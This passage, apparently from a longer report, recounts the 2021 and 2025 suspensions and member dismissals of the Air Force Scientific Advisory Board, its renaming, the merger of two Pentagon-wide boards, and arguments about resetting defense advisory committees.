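Austin's stated reason was that good stewardship required the department to keep checking that each committee was still worth having. But his spokesman, John Kirby, told reporters that "frenetic activity" in the boards' membership between November and January had helped drive the decision, according to Stars and Stripes' *Austin will dismiss all Pentagon policy board members*. In those months Christopher Miller, the acting Secretary of Defense, had appointed President Trump's former campaign manager Corey Lewandowski to the Defense Business Board and former House Speaker Newt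 Gingrich to the Defense Policy Board.

The Associated Press' *Pentagon chief purges defense boards of Trump appointees* (2021) reports that the several hundred members dismissed included more than 30 such late appointees. Most of those dismissed therefore had nothing to do with the appointments that worried Austin. None of these reports mentions a late appointment to the Air Force's board.

An unnamed official defended the blanket dismissal as "equitable, fair, and uniformly consistent", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It was not quite uniform. Austin had no power over members appointed by the President or Congress, but he also chose to keep the members of two boards of actuaries, whom the Secretary of Defense appoints. He made no such exception for the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board.

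The department announced the dismissals to the press on February 2, before it had told the members. A department news story said that Austin had directed the members to resign, but a spokeswoman, Susan Gough, then said that the department had neither asked for resignations nor terminated anyone. She said it had "concluded their service".

Kirby announced on September 2 that 16 committees could restart, according to MeriTalk's *Defense Sec. Austin Restarts 16 DoD Advisory Boards*. The Air Force's board appears in the department's list, *DoD Advisory Committees Approved for Resumption of Operations* (2021), and was among the first to return. Austin may have made the decision in August, since Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Leaders Named to Advisory Panel on Women's Service* dates the approval of another committee in the same batch to that month. He had cleared 27 boards by December 6 and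 36 by February 9, 2022.

The board still had no members after it was cleared. Nils Sandell took the oath as chair on March 11, 2022, after what AFMC Command News called a "13-month effort" to restart the board. More than six of those months came after the September announcement, so filling the position took almost as long as deciding whether to keep the board.

### The new name

During the review Frank Kendall, by then Secretary of the Air Force, recommended replacing "US Air Force" in the board's name with "Department of the Air Force", according to AFMC Command News. He wanted the name to show that the board also served the Space Force. The department's September 2021 list already used the new name, five months before the Federal Register's *Charter Amendment of Department of Defense Federal Advisory Committees* (2022) made it official.

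The change made little difference to what the board studied. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, long before the Space Force existed, the board had examined why newly launched satellites take so long to check before they can start work. The board's 2015 study of cyber weaknesses covered spacecraft as well as aircraft. The board also did not need a new superior, because the Secretary of the Air Force, whom it already advised, has headed the Space Force since its creation in 2019.

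The new name makes it harder to treat space as a side subject. The 2022 charter includes a permanent subcommittee on space, and one of the four studies for fiscal 2025 was about commanding operations in space. But the growth of the Space Force might have led to both even under the old name.

The size of the board changed much more than its subjects did. It had 50 scientists and researchers in 2015, according to Defense News' *Air Force study shows potential limits of quantum tech* (2015), but the charter amendment of February 2022 limits it to 20 members. The cut could have come at any time between those dates, and the 2015 figure may include consultants brought in for particular studies. Still, a board of 20 doing four studies a year depends far more on outside help than a board of 50 doing three.

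### The pause and the dismissals of 2025

The second suspension began with a directive on February 13, 2025, when a Pentagon personnel official gave the committees until February 21 to justify their existence, according to Seck's *DOD advisory committees must prove 'warrior ethos' in new directive*. The new Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, was then trying to cut 8 percent from the military's budget.

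On March 7 Hegseth's chief of staff ordered a 45-day review and told the committees to stop all work and spending. *Pentagon launches review of advisory boards* (Bertuca, 2025) identified him as Joe Kasper. The Department of Defense attached Kasper's memo to a later one, *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025). The opening of Kasper's memo is almost word for word that of Austin's 2021 order, including the awkward statement that committees "have, and will continue to provide" an important role, so whoever drafted it evidently had the earlier text.

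For the first review, Austin asked how each committee served the department's priorities and the National Defense Strategy. For the second, Kasper asked for a single page on how each committee's advice had benefited the country and how it fitted the President's goals and Hegseth's priorities, the first of which was "restoring the warrior ethos". Sponsors also had 14 days to list each committee's members, report eight years of its costs, describe what had happened to its recommendations, and recommend keeping, merging or ending it.

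On March 14, a week after the pause took effect, the Federal Register published an Air Force notice that the board would meet on March 27 and 28. It published the cancellation on March 25.

Hegseth ended the members' service on April 23, 2025. He wrote that the department needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes" and that the review, which had just finished, had informed the decision. He did not publish any findings with the order. Sponsors had two days to tell the members and 30 days to recommend new ones. Recommendations were due around May 23, but the department did not announce the board's new members until almost 14 months later.

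The order did allow the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Stephen Feinberg, to keep individual members if a committee needed them to continue work essential to national security. The Pentagon did not respond to a request for details about whom he kept, according to *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (Maher, 2025). There is no sign that he kept anyone on this board. The Air Force described all 14 of the July 2026 appointees as new, and they do not include Schmidt, whom it had announced as vice chair in July 2024. Schmidt probably held the post for about nine months.

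The dismissals also came halfway through the board's four studies for fiscal 2025. The members had at most four days to finish anything between the end of the pause and the deadline for telling them of their dismissal. Air Force staff could have kept and used the panels' working papers, but they could not have turned them into advice from the board, because the members had to deliberate on that advice first. The members who arrived in 2026 could resume a study only if the secretary assigned it.

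### The restoration of September 2025

In May 2025 a Pentagon official, Bob Salesses, recommended ending 14 of the department's advisory committees. Military Times reported that Hegseth rejected most of that advice in an internal memo of September 8 and brought the committees back in four phases. Sponsors could resume spending on a committee while they waited for its new members, but they had to check its charter against the President's priorities.

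The Air Force's board is missing from all four phases in the published list and from the list of committees already back at work. It seems unlikely that Hegseth had decided to abolish it. Salesses wanted to end 14 committees, but only two were ended, according to Military Times, and this board was not one of them. The department renewed the board's charter the following May.

The list may contain mistakes. It shows a "Strategic Research and Development Program Scientific Advisory Board" as already back at work, but according to the same article, one of the two boards that Hegseth did not keep had almost the same name. If the Air Force's board was in the plan, the second phase is the best guess, because that phase included the Army Science Board, the Navy's science and technology board and the Air University Board of Visitors, which has the same sponsor as the Air Force's board.

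Even a place in the plan did not guarantee a committee's survival. The Defense Advisory Committee on Women in the Services was in the third phase, and Hegseth ordered it abolished on September 17, nine days after restoring it. His press secretary accused it of a "divisive feminist agenda", according to Military Times' *Hegseth terminates women's advisory group, slams 'divisive' agenda* (2025). The committee was 75 years old, and the department had fully or partly adopted 97 percent of its recommendations as of 2019. Like the Air Force's board, it was discretionary, so neither its age nor its record gave it any legal protection.

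### The merger of two Pentagon-wide boards

The September plan included both the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. Less than five months later, on January 29, 2026, Hegseth approved their merger into a Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presented the merger as the end of an "alphabet‑soup era of indecisive overlapping groups".

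The two boards had worked differently, as Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) explains. The Defense Innovation Board dated from 2016 and brought in business leaders such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It met in public, and the Pentagon adopted the board's ethical principles for military AI in 2020. The Defense Science Board was about 70 years old, met in private and wrote reports on specific problems, such as reforming weapons testing. The merged board held a fully closed three-day meeting in May 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

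The Air Force's board was probably left out of the merger because it serves the Secretary of the Air Force. In 2021 the two merged boards had the same sponsor, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, so combining them was a reorganization within one office. Including the Air Force's board would have taken a source of advice away from the Secretary of the Air Force, along with the reviews of the Air Force's laboratory.

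The Air Force's board still overlaps with the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, whose *Current Efforts* lists new uses of space assets, cyber systems and electronic warfare among the subjects of one permanent subcommittee. The Air Force's board also works on all three, so a later secretary looking for duplication could find some.

One of the Defense Science Board's studies survived both the dismissals and the merger. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress had required the board to assess whether the missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll should join the department's official group of major test ranges. The assignment listed in the Defense Science Board's *Current Studies* appears almost unchanged among the merged board's tasks, and it was the subject of the May 2026 meeting. No statute required the Air Force board's four unfinished studies, so when Kendall, the secretary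 who had assigned them, left office in January 2025, his successor was free to drop them.

### The two episodes compared

Neither Austin nor Hegseth cited a law that specifically allowed him to dismiss the members. Under a general rule of American law, an official who can appoint someone can also remove that person unless a statute says otherwise, and no statute protects this board's members from removal.

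| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New secretary's review, after late appointments to other boards | New secretary's review, followed by a call for "fresh thinking" |
| Legal basis | Secretary of Defense's power over appointments and discretionary committees | The same |
| Treatment of members | Service ended by February 16, 2021 | Service ended around April 25, 2025; exceptions possible, none known |
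| Length of the gap | 405 days, from the suspension to Sandell's oath | 500 days, from the pause to the announcement of new members |
| Outcome | Restart under a new name | Restart with 14 members and six empty seats |

The two gaps total 905 days, about 45 percent of the time between Austin's order and the appointments of July 2026.

### Arguments for and against a reset

Supporters of a reset can point out that committees tend to outlive their purpose and that officials rarely volunteer to close their own. Reviewing all committees at once can also reveal boards that duplicate each other, which was one of the reasons Kirby gave in 2021. Dismissing every member means a new secretary doesn't have to judge hundreds of people one by one or appear to single out the other party's appointees.

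Eliahu Niewood, who chaired the Air Force's board from 2011 to 2014, conditionally welcomed the 2021 pause in Defense One's *What Can the Pentagon Realistically Get from Its Advisory Boards?* (2021). His main complaint was that approving members and consultants took many months and kept getting slower. He thought the pause would be "well worth it" if the review cut approval to a few weeks and spread good practice among the boards. The reset failed that test, since Sandell took office six months after the board got permission to restart, and the next set of members took more than a year.

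Niewood also described what the Air Force loses when it has no board. The board put professors, industry engineers, laboratory analysts and serving officers on the same study, and could do so faster than the Air Force could hire a contractor. He wrote that a study on forward basing fed into the service's plans for operating from scattered airfields. The board also tested ideas that their promoters called revolutionary, and found most of them physically impossible, impractical or unimportant. As a former chair, Niewood has reason to think well of the board, but this last claim is believable because few people who work in a program, or sell to it, want to say that it won't work.

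Hegseth's argument for fresh thinking is weaker for this board than for most advisory boards. The selection process is already meant to replace about a quarter of the members each year, and two of the 14 people he approved in 2026 had served before.

Resets can also make the boards more partisan, even if a secretary intends the opposite. In *Remixed Defense Advisory Boards Reflect Partisan Shift*, Spoehr, Waite and Kilkenny-Smith (2022) reported the conservative Heritage Foundation's analysis of 11 influential boards between 2019 and 2022, and argued that the boards' membership had shifted with the change of administration. A count of party ties is little guide to the quality of advice on radar, but it gives the next secretary a reason to reset the boards again. Maher describes the dismissals since late 2020 as "tit-for-tat".

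In *Reimagining Defense Advisory Boards*, a study by the research organization RAND, Weinbaum, Myers and Shelton (2022) proposed a less drastic method, which was to put a board on hiatus if the secretary or senior sponsor has no use for it, so that the department could "turn boards on and off." They interviewed 16 current and former Defense Department officials and concluded that a board does best on a specific problem that the secretary cares about and the department cannot solve alone. They also recommended cutting the paperwork the department adds when it applies FACA. The proposal is sensible, though the sample was small and the Office of the Secretary of Defense paid for the work.

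It also differs from what happened in 2021 and 2025, when the Secretary of Defense stopped the work of nearly every board at once, whether or not its sponsor wanted its advice. Kendall clearly wanted this board's advice, since he later gave it an extra study on generative AI. If a hiatus left the members in their seats, the board could restart with a phone call and a meeting notice instead of a new round of nominations. However, a sponsor could also use a hiatus to silence a board that had become inconvenient. A hiatus would have kept the members in their seats in 2025 only if Hegseth had agreed to use it, because he had the power to end their appointments.
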